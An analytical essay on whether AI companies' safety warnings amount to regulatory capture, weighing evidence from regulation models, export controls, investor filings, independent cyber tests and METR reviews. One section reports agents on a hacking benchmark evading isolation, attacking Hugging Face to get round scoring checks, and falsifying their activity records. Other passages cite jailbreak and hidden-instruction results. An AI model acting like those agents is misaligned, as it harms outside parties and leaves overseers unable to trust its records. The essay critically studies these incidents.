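Requiring approval also gives officials more power over who competes, so companies have more to gain by influencing them. The philosopher Thomas Metcalf argued in *AI Safety and Regulatory Capture* (2025) that AI safety rules are especially likely to be captured, and that influential proposals for such rules had neglected the problem. One reason, according to the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, is that lawmakers lack expertise and turn to the companies they want to regulate. It describes the result as guardrails "that double as moats", meaning that the rules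 also protect those companies from competitors.

This is a good reason to worry about a licensing agency whose standards only a few companies could help write. It is a weaker objection to a short law with published thresholds, because outsiders can see whom it exempts. Companies can also use their influence to prevent regulation. The AI Accountability Lab's *Big AI's Regulatory Capture* examined 100 articles published around the negotiations on the EU AI Act and three international AI summits, and counted 249 cases that fitted known patterns of corporate capture. The count covers influence described in the articles, whether or not it changed a rule.

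A weak rule can also help a large developer by shifting work to its customers. Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari (2025) modeled this mathematically in *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation*. In their model, a general developer creates an AI system and a specialist adapts it, for example for hospitals. Each can pay to make it safer, and they share the revenue.

In their simplest example, the two split the revenue equally, and the cost to each is the square of the safety it adds. Without regulation, each adds 0.25, so the product's safety is 0.5. A rule that requires the specialist to reach 0.4 looks harmless, since the product is already safer than that. But the general developer can now add nothing, because the law forces the specialist to make up the difference. Their formulas give these results:

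| | No rule | Specialist must reach 0.4 |
|---|---|---|
| Safety added by the general developer | 0.25 | 0 |
| Safety added by the specialist | 0.25 | 0.4 |
| Safety of the product | 0.5 | 0.4 |
| General developer's profit from safety | 0.19 | 0.20 |
| Specialist's profit from safety | 0.19 | 0.04 |

The rule makes the product less safe and leaves the specialist worse off. Laufer and colleagues found that a rule that applies only to the general developer cannot have this effect. Strong enough rules for both companies can benefit everyone. For example, if the general developer must reach a safety level of 0.5 and the finished product must reach 1, safety doubles and each company's profit from the product rises to 0.25. Neither company would do this voluntarily, because each would rather leave the safety work to the other.

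The model assumes that customers pay more for safer products, which may not be true when the people harmed are not the customers. It also includes only one general developer, so it cannot show whether a rule would keep out that developer's competitors. Still, it gives some reason to doubt that regulating only the uses of AI, as OpenAI preferred in Europe, would protect smaller companies.

### Open-weight models

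Open-weight models are the hardest case because the features that help small companies also make the models difficult to control. A start-up can adapt one without paying OpenAI or Anthropic for each use, but a criminal can also retrain one to remove its safeguards. A rule that treats all developers alike can therefore affect them very differently:

| Requirement | Developer that keeps its model private | Developer that releases the weights |
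|---|---|---|
| Publish a safety plan and test results | Can comply | Can comply |
| Report serious incidents | Can monitor use on its own servers | Knows only what others report |
| Fix a fault after release | Can update the model for everyone | Cannot make people install the fix |
| Shut the model down | Can stop all authorised use | Can shut down only its own copies |
| Pay for harm that users cause | Can detect and ban some users | Has little control over users |

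The first requirement would do little to discourage open-weight releases, but the last could end them, even if the law never mentioned open weights. To reduce this problem, SB 1047 required developers to be able to shut down only the copies they controlled, but it still left them open to the liability that Meta objected to.

A fair test is how much danger an open-weight model adds beyond what people can already do with private models, other open models and the internet. In July 2024 the US National Telecommunications and Information Administration, which advises the president, concluded that there was not enough evidence to justify restricting open weights and recommended that the government watch for new risks. AI models have become far more capable since then, so its conclusion is weak evidence about the newest ones. Still, a government agency with no AI model to sell took the same side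 as Meta at the time.

Warnings about Chinese open-weight models benefit American companies more directly. In March 2025 OpenAI described DeepSeek to the White House as "state-controlled" and suggested banning Chinese-made models in the United States and allied countries. DeepSeek was giving away models that competed with OpenAI's paid products.

Even so, some of the danger is real. In September 2025 the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the US Commerce Department, published tests of DeepSeek's models. When testers used a common trick for getting round safeguards, one DeepSeek model complied with 94% of plainly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models. Software agents built on it were also 12 times as likely to follow hostile instructions hidden in their tasks. The department wants American AI to succeed, so its choice of tests deserves some suspicion. But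 anyone can download the DeepSeek model and repeat the tests, whereas no security agency published a review of DJI's drones.

These results support a rule that companies should not use easily hijacked agents for sensitive work, whichever country the agents come from, more strongly than they support a ban on Chinese models. The 94% figure matters less for criminals, who can also remove the safeguards from American open-weight models. Sending private data to DeepSeek's app risks Chinese government access, but a company that runs the model on its own isolated computers sends no data to DeepSeek.

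Anthropic gives a related warning about distillation, in which a competitor trains a model on the outputs of a better one. *The China Clause* (Zhou, 2026) reports that Anthropic told investors distillation could help rivals launch cheaper products and copy its models' abilities without its safety controls. Restricting distillation would address both the threat to Anthropic's profits from cheaper products and the threat to the public from models without those controls.

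### The June 2026 export controls

The strictest American action against an AI model so far was against Anthropic itself. The company released its two most powerful models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, on 9 June 2026. Oninvest reports that three days later the Commerce Department ordered it to block all foreign nationals from using them, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic shut off both models for every customer but kept its older models available (Kahn, 2026, *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models*). It restored both models on 1 July, after the government lifted the order.

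DW reports that the government was worried about "jailbreaking", or getting round a model's safeguards. According to LBC, Anthropic replied that rival companies' models had shown a similar ability to find minor bugs in code. If Anthropic is right, the order disadvantaged one company without removing much of the danger.

This counts against the theory that Anthropic spreads fear to gain a commercial advantage. A company that keeps telling officials its products could be dangerous gives them a reason to take those products off the market. But the order does not prove that Anthropic's warnings are sincere, since a selfish strategy can backfire. The government was also not a neutral judge of the danger. It had been fighting Anthropic since February over the company's refusal to allow some military and surveillance uses of its models. *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan,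 2026) notes that a district court found in August that the government had retaliated against Anthropic in that dispute. An appeals court upheld one of the government's measures in September.

The June order also shows how much a rule's design matters to small companies. It took effect immediately, and a start-up with a single model might not have survived it. Under SB 53, by contrast, developers know in advance whether they are covered and what they must do.

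### What Anthropic told investors

Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), a document that companies must file before first selling shares to the American public, was public on 26 October 2026. In passages that Lansing quotes, Anthropic told investors that the rules it supports could "slow our growth relative to competitors". It also warned that regulators could use its disclosures to demand more of it than of "less transparent competitors".

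Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic IPO filing warns of ‘political backlash’ over AI safety*, adds that Anthropic listed the return of export controls among its risks and said it expected to keep speaking out on AI policy. Zhou reports a further warning that strict Western rules could help competitors in less regulated countries.

Companies can be sued for misleading investors, so these statements carry somewhat more weight than a press release. But lawyers fill such documents with everything that might go wrong, because investors who were warned find it harder to sue. They have much less reason to list ways regulation might help the company. If Anthropic did expect safety rules to weaken its rivals, it would be unlikely to say so in the risk section.

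Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, concludes from the filing that Anthropic will not slow AI development unless the rest of the industry does too. This fits Amodei's call in September for industry-wide limits. The June order is better evidence than the filing that Anthropic's warnings can hurt its business, because the company had to withdraw its two best models.

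## Whether people without a stake share the AI warnings

Neither Anthropic's losses in June nor its profits prove whether its models are dangerous. The earlier disputes suggest that better evidence includes agreement from people with nothing to gain, insiders who speak against their own interests, specific claims that someone has checked, and openness to outside tests. For AI, this evidence differs across three dangers: AI could break into computer networks, people could misuse it to make weapons, especially biological ones, and AI systems could escape their developers' control.

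### What the people who warn stand to gain

| Who warns | What they could gain | What they could lose |
|---|---|---|
| Heads of frontier developers | Rules that burden rivals; a reputation for powerful or careful products | Sales, if governments restrict their models |
| Academics | Attention and research funding | Their reputation, if they are wrong |
| Safety nonprofits | Donations and influence | Access to companies they criticise |
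| Government testers | Bigger budgets | Access to models, which companies often give voluntarily |
| Staff who quit | A public platform, or a job with a rival | Salary and shares |

Heads of frontier developers have the clearest commercial interest. The Future of Life Institute (2025), a nonprofit that campaigns for limits on AI, has collected their warnings. Anthropic's Dario Amodei told Congress in 2023 that AI might help people make biological weapons within two to three years. He and three of his co-founders also signed a statement on the risk of human extinction.

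Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, who did much of the early research behind today's AI, signed it too. Hinton left Google in 2023 and said he wanted to talk about the dangers without having to consider the effect on the company. In 2025 Bengio launched LawZero, a nonprofit that raised about $30 million from donors to develop safer AI. Public concern helps him raise money, so he has some stake in the warnings. But the accusation is that people give warnings to profit from rules that shut out start-ups, and neither man profits from such rules.

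Their agreement would be stronger evidence if everyone who warns had reached that view independently. Many of them know one another, read the same arguments and rely on the same donors. One of the largest donors to AI safety research, the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz, was also an early investor in Anthropic, so accusers can fairly ask who is independent. Such ties don't always determine what people say, though. Jaan Tallinn, who led Anthropic's first big funding round, also co-founded the Future of Life Institute, which now condemns the company.

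Some insiders have risked losing money to speak freely. Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024 after losing confidence that it would behave responsibly as its models approached human abilities. OpenAI asked departing staff to promise never to criticise it, and its terms let it cancel the shares of those who refused. Kokotajlo refused, although he expected to lose about $1.7 million, most of his family's wealth. After Vox published the terms that May, OpenAI apologised and said it would not cancel anyone's vested shares.

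His refusal is strong evidence that he believed what he said, but weaker evidence that he was right, because he was predicting how a company would handle systems that nobody had built yet. David Lochridge, by contrast, could point to holes in a piece of Titan's hull.

Jan Leike, who had helped lead OpenAI's research on controlling advanced AI, also resigned that May, complaining that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". He joined Anthropic within weeks, so an accuser can say that he now works for a competitor.

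OpenAI's terms also make the silence of other former employees less reassuring. *What could be more topical on the EAF*, a critical post on the Effective Altruism Forum, alleges that Anthropic put similar clauses in severance agreements and backed down only after people criticised OpenAI.

Current employees have also spoken up, but at less risk. More than 1,100 people at AI companies, nearly half of them at Anthropic, signed the July 2026 statement about competitive pressure. Their executives had signed it, so few were defying an employer.

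### What the sceptics stand to gain

Marc Andreessen, Andrew Ng and David Sacks all had investments that strict AI rules could hurt. Yann LeCun worked for Meta when he accused its rivals of regulatory capture, and has since started a company to develop a different kind of AI. He gains if investors decide that today's leading models are neither very dangerous nor very promising.

Mistral, which releases open-weight models, has a similar interest. In Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026), the company objected that a few companies were deciding "behind closed doors" what is safe for everyone else. The objection is about who should decide, and it would hold even if the danger were real.

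Other sceptics, such as Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan, have no frontier model to sell or start-up to protect. They set out their sceptical view in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* in November 2026. Kapoor and Narayanan also wrote a well-known book, *AI Snake Oil*, so they have a reputation as sceptics to defend, much as Hinton has one for warning about AI.

The three researchers expect AI to keep improving quickly and to transform society. But they argue that its effects will arrive more slowly, at the pace people and organisations change. They take seriously the possibility that AI will automate AI research, but don't assume that this leads to superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability. They also see a growing gap between AI's performance on tasks with checkable answers and its performance on open-ended ones.

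These sceptics therefore disagree with Amodei mostly about how fast and how far AI will go. They call society's resilience the most neglected defence against AI's risks, so their scepticism doesn't support the claim that the dangers are a fiction. Disinterested experts are divided, though, on whether people will lose control of AI.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for other developers. An agent is an AI model that can take actions, such as running programs, as well as answer questions. OpenAI had set tens of thousands of agents to work on ExploitGym, a collection of hacking exercises. An agent passed an exercise by exploiting a particular flaw in a program and retrieving a piece of data, called a flag, as proof. Some of the exercises had mistakenly been made impossible to pass.

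METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, sent two of its staff and a contractor from another research group to OpenAI for a total of six days. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) gives their findings. OpenAI had meant to keep the agents apart, but about 1,200 of them found a way to communicate with one another through a shared store of software, where they posted more than 70,000 messages and files.

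Within hours the agents had worked out how to produce flags without doing the exercises. But they believed the scoring program would check how they had got the flags, although OpenAI had never switched that check on. About 700 agents attacked Hugging Face, mainly hoping to learn how the scoring worked so they could get round the check.

The agents recognised that the attack was unethical and unrelated to their assigned tasks, but more than 90% of the 533 agents already established on the message board quickly joined in. Some also falsified parts of their own activity records, apparently to fool the scoring program rather than the humans.

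The Hugging Face attack supports an important part of the warning about loss of control. Nobody told the agents to attack an outside company, and the barriers OpenAI relied on to separate them failed. One of the investigators called the attack "a major warning shot" in a personal post, *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*.

The attack is weak evidence for the most extreme warnings. The agents were all trying to get a passing score on their exercises. The attack faded after many of their runs ended on 12 July, and Hugging Face cut off their access the next day. They had also been doing hacking exercises, which may have made an attack seem a more natural step than it would to an agent preparing a tax return.

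It remains unknown whether the agents would have done something worse, partly because OpenAI's terms excluded that question from the investigation. The terms also excluded how the behaviour had arisen in training, whether it belonged to a wider pattern, and a later breach of OpenAI's own systems. METR had previously argued that outsiders should be able to trace such behaviour to particular training runs. It acknowledged that a full investigation might take weeks or months, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations*.

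METR has interests of its own. It took no payment from OpenAI but used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models. It also admits that it depends on good relations with AI companies, and that while drafting the report it worried about discouraging them from inviting investigators in future. An alarming report brings METR attention, but its dependence on AI companies gives it a reason to soften its findings. The findings embarrassed OpenAI, so they are hard to explain as a favour to the company.

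Accusers can reply that a frontier developer caused the break-in, so it is a reason to supervise OpenAI, not to burden start-ups. That is a strong argument for rules that apply only above a threshold, and those who make it accept that the danger is real.

### The British cyber tests

The best evidence about cyberattacks comes from the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that sells no AI. In April 2026 it reported that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to complete the institute's simulated attack on a small, weakly defended company network, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts.

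The institute then spent five months designing and building a much harder network, called Zero Energy, with the security firm SpecterOps. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reviewed the design. Earlier networks had contained a deliberate weak path for models to find, but Zero Energy had none. On 1 December the institute published its results for three OpenAI models, which Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, reports:

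| | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-6.2 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|
| Successful runs | None | 11 of 11 completed | 12 of 12 |
| Median time | – | 42.6 hours | 15.4 hours |
| Median cost | – | $429 | $168 |

The head of the institute said he and his colleagues had expected the network "to hold for a lot longer". Twelve successes in 12 runs are consistent with a true success rate as low as about 74%. The greater uncertainty is how closely other networks resemble this one.

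The test conditions also helped the models. The AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that the testers had disabled the safeguards that the public would face. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) adds that no security team was watching the network and that a setup error gave the model a head start. At a real company, staff might notice an intruder during the 15 hours a typical run took.

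*Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by the private security company Irregular, also reports limits. In a test on real software and hardware, the model solved 39% of the hard challenges, up from 17% for GPT-5.6 Sol, but none of the hardest group.

OpenAI rates a model "Critical" if it can, for example, find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected real systems without human help. It gave GPT-6.2 Astra that rating, and the institute said its own results supported this. Those results would be the same whatever OpenAI's motive was. This matters because a model that can defeat a hardened network sounds worth paying for, so an accuser might call the rating an advertisement.

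A demanding test by people with nothing to sell has therefore supported the warning that AI can carry out serious cyberattacks. The test doesn't show how often such attacks would succeed against alert defenders, or how soon criminals will have a comparable model without safeguards. In 2025 the institute found that open-weight models were 6 to 10 months behind the best private ones on cyber tasks, and in a later test it found a smaller gap. It cautioned that this did not predict whether open-weight models would match the most recent jumps in ability.

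### Why warnings about weapons are harder to check

There is less evidence on biological weapons. The two to three years that Amodei mentioned to Congress ended in July 2026, and nobody has publicly documented an attack that depended on AI. This doesn't refute him, because he was predicting what AI would make possible, and few people want to carry out such an attack.

Some independent evidence suggests that AI models have knowledge relevant to growing dangerous viruses. In the *Virology Capabilities Test* (2025), Götting and colleagues asked models and virologists about practical laboratory problems. OpenAI's o3 answered about 44% correctly, while the virologists averaged 22% on questions from their own specialities. But growing a dangerous virus also takes equipment, materials and manual skill, which a written test doesn't measure.

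Openness is harder to demand from AI companies than it was from Theranos. A laboratory can publish its cholesterol results without hurting anyone, but a company that published its model's most dangerous answers might help an attacker. Companies therefore have a good reason for secrecy, but that secrecy also lets them issue warnings that the public can't verify. Government testers can examine the answers privately and publish only their conclusions. Until more testers do this, warnings about weapons deserve less confidence than warnings about cyberattacks, even though the possible harm is larger.

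### What Anthropic let outsiders publish

OceanGate and Theranos withheld evidence that might have shown their products were dangerous. Frontier AI developers hold evidence that could support their own warnings, so a company whose warnings are true should want outsiders to see it. Anthropic has shared some of its evidence with outsiders.

One of its main warnings is about recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds better AI. If models improve faster than people can test them, their developers may lose track of what the models can do. From August to October 2026, METR staff spent 11 weeks examining whether AI was already speeding up Anthropic's research. They studied internal data on performance, computing and staffing, and interviewed about 15 employees. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) notes that METR again took no payment but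 accepted free use of the company's models.

METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, at least on well-specified tasks. It guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the current acceleration. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) lists several reasons for caution. The estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times the earlier rate, depending on the method, and falls to 1.4 when METR includes other companies' models. METR also lacked unrestricted access to Anthropic's internal systems and unreleased models.

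Much of the evidence came from tasks with clear answers, so the result doesn't settle the argument with Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan. They already accept that AI does well on such tasks, but doubt that this carries over to open-ended ones.

The public can't check most of METR's reasoning. According to its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted "a majority of the evidence we found most informative". The company's stated aim was to remove confidential information that "could accelerate other AI developers".

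That reason fits a sincere concern about safety, because publishing the methods could speed up the race that Anthropic warns about. It fits a commercial motive equally well, because the same methods help Anthropic stay ahead. Outsiders can't tell which motive is behind the redactions from the redactions alone. Still, Anthropic let METR see the evidence and disclose that there were redactions. The arrangement resembles the confidential safety case that Seneca filed for its firefighting drones, except that METR, unlike the FAA, can't stop anything.

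In its public risk report in August, Anthropic acknowledged that AI had sped up its research considerably, though by less than "a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares this with the private version that METR read, in which Anthropic's central estimate was just under two, but the company thought the true figure could plausibly be higher. METR calculated 1.97 from one of Anthropic's indicators.

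Anthropic made the danger sound more certainly below a worrying level than its private report did, whereas a company trying to frighten people into regulating its rivals would have rounded that number up. Anthropic's likely motive was that a factor of two would have put it close to a warning threshold in its own safety policy. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the models Anthropic had in mid-July was low, but thought the company might already have crossed its early-warning threshold.

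METR (2026) had also criticised an earlier risk report, from February, because its evidence, which included a small survey of Anthropic staff, did not adequately support its conclusion. METR has now made this criticism in public twice, which suggests that free access hasn't won its approval. The episode also shows that a company may exaggerate distant dangers that would justify rules and understate present ones that would restrict its own work, so outsiders need to check both kinds of claim.

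### The statement against Anthropic

On 18 November 2026, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading, the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco nonprofit, published *The MisAnthropic Statement*. Its signers call Anthropic "not a safe AI company". They accuse it of warning that self-improving AI could escape human control while racing to build such AI first, and of using its reputation for safety to attract investors and staff. They also say it has weakened its safety pledges and "lobbied for self-serving regulation".

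Constantin (2026) points out in *‘Not a safe AI company’* that the signers rarely agree about AI. They include the leaders of PauseAI, which campaigns to halt the development of more powerful models, and Guillaume Verdon, who founded a movement to build AI as fast as possible. The psychologist Steven Pinker, the economist Oliver Hart and the computer scientist Judea Pearl also signed.

Some signers have commercial interests. Igor Babuschkin runs an AI company and co-founded another, xAI, which competes with Anthropic. Thomas Wolf co-founded Hugging Face, whose business depends on open models. Mary Rasenberger heads the Authors Guild, which has fought AI companies over their use of books. Signing also takes very little effort, so the length of the list is weak evidence.

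The signers who campaign for stricter limits are the most informative, because a simple account of incumbents protecting their market doesn't explain their position. They want to stop Anthropic's most valuable work, whereas we would expect the people most afraid of AI to be Anthropic's allies if that fear were mainly a tool for protecting the company. In the Future of Life Institute's *Leading figures condemn Anthropic for reckless race to recursive self-improvement* (2026), the institute's president, Anthony Aguirre, calls on Anthropic to abandon self-improving AI immediately and to push for binding laws that make its competitors do the same.

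Such a law would most restrict the companies closest to building self-improving AI, so it would make little sense as a way to protect them. It would also be close to a ban, and earlier disputes give good reason to ask whether a narrower rule would work, but that question is about the remedy rather than the danger. The campaigners don't sell AI models, and they regard the danger as greater than Anthropic's proposals imply.

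Even the charge of self-serving lobbying may mean opposite things to different signers. The Future of Life Institute complains that Anthropic would not back California's SB 1047 until legislators had removed key provisions, so it thinks the company's preferred rules are too weak. An accelerationist is more likely to think they are too strict, but both could sign because the wording mentions no particular law.

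People who accuse Anthropic of regulatory capture can reply that the company could still profit from fears that other people hold sincerely, just as Yandle's bootleggers needed sincere Baptists but did not need the Baptists to like them. A public quarrel with campaigners might even make Anthropic's own proposals look moderate. They can also point out that the signers agree with part of the accusation, that Anthropic uses safety to gain money and influence.

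Accusers can add that a company that truly feared self-improving AI would not be building it. Max Tegmark, who chairs the Future of Life Institute and shares the warnings, makes the same point, complaining that Anthropic describes the technology to investors as a "competitive advantage". Anthropic answers that if it stopped alone, others would take the lead. That answer may be sincere, but it also conveniently lets the company keep selling AI while warning about it.

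These replies are good reasons to discount what Anthropic says about its motives and the rules it prefers. They are much weaker reasons to discount the evidence from Hugging Face and the British tests, which came mostly from OpenAI's models and doesn't rely on Anthropic's word.
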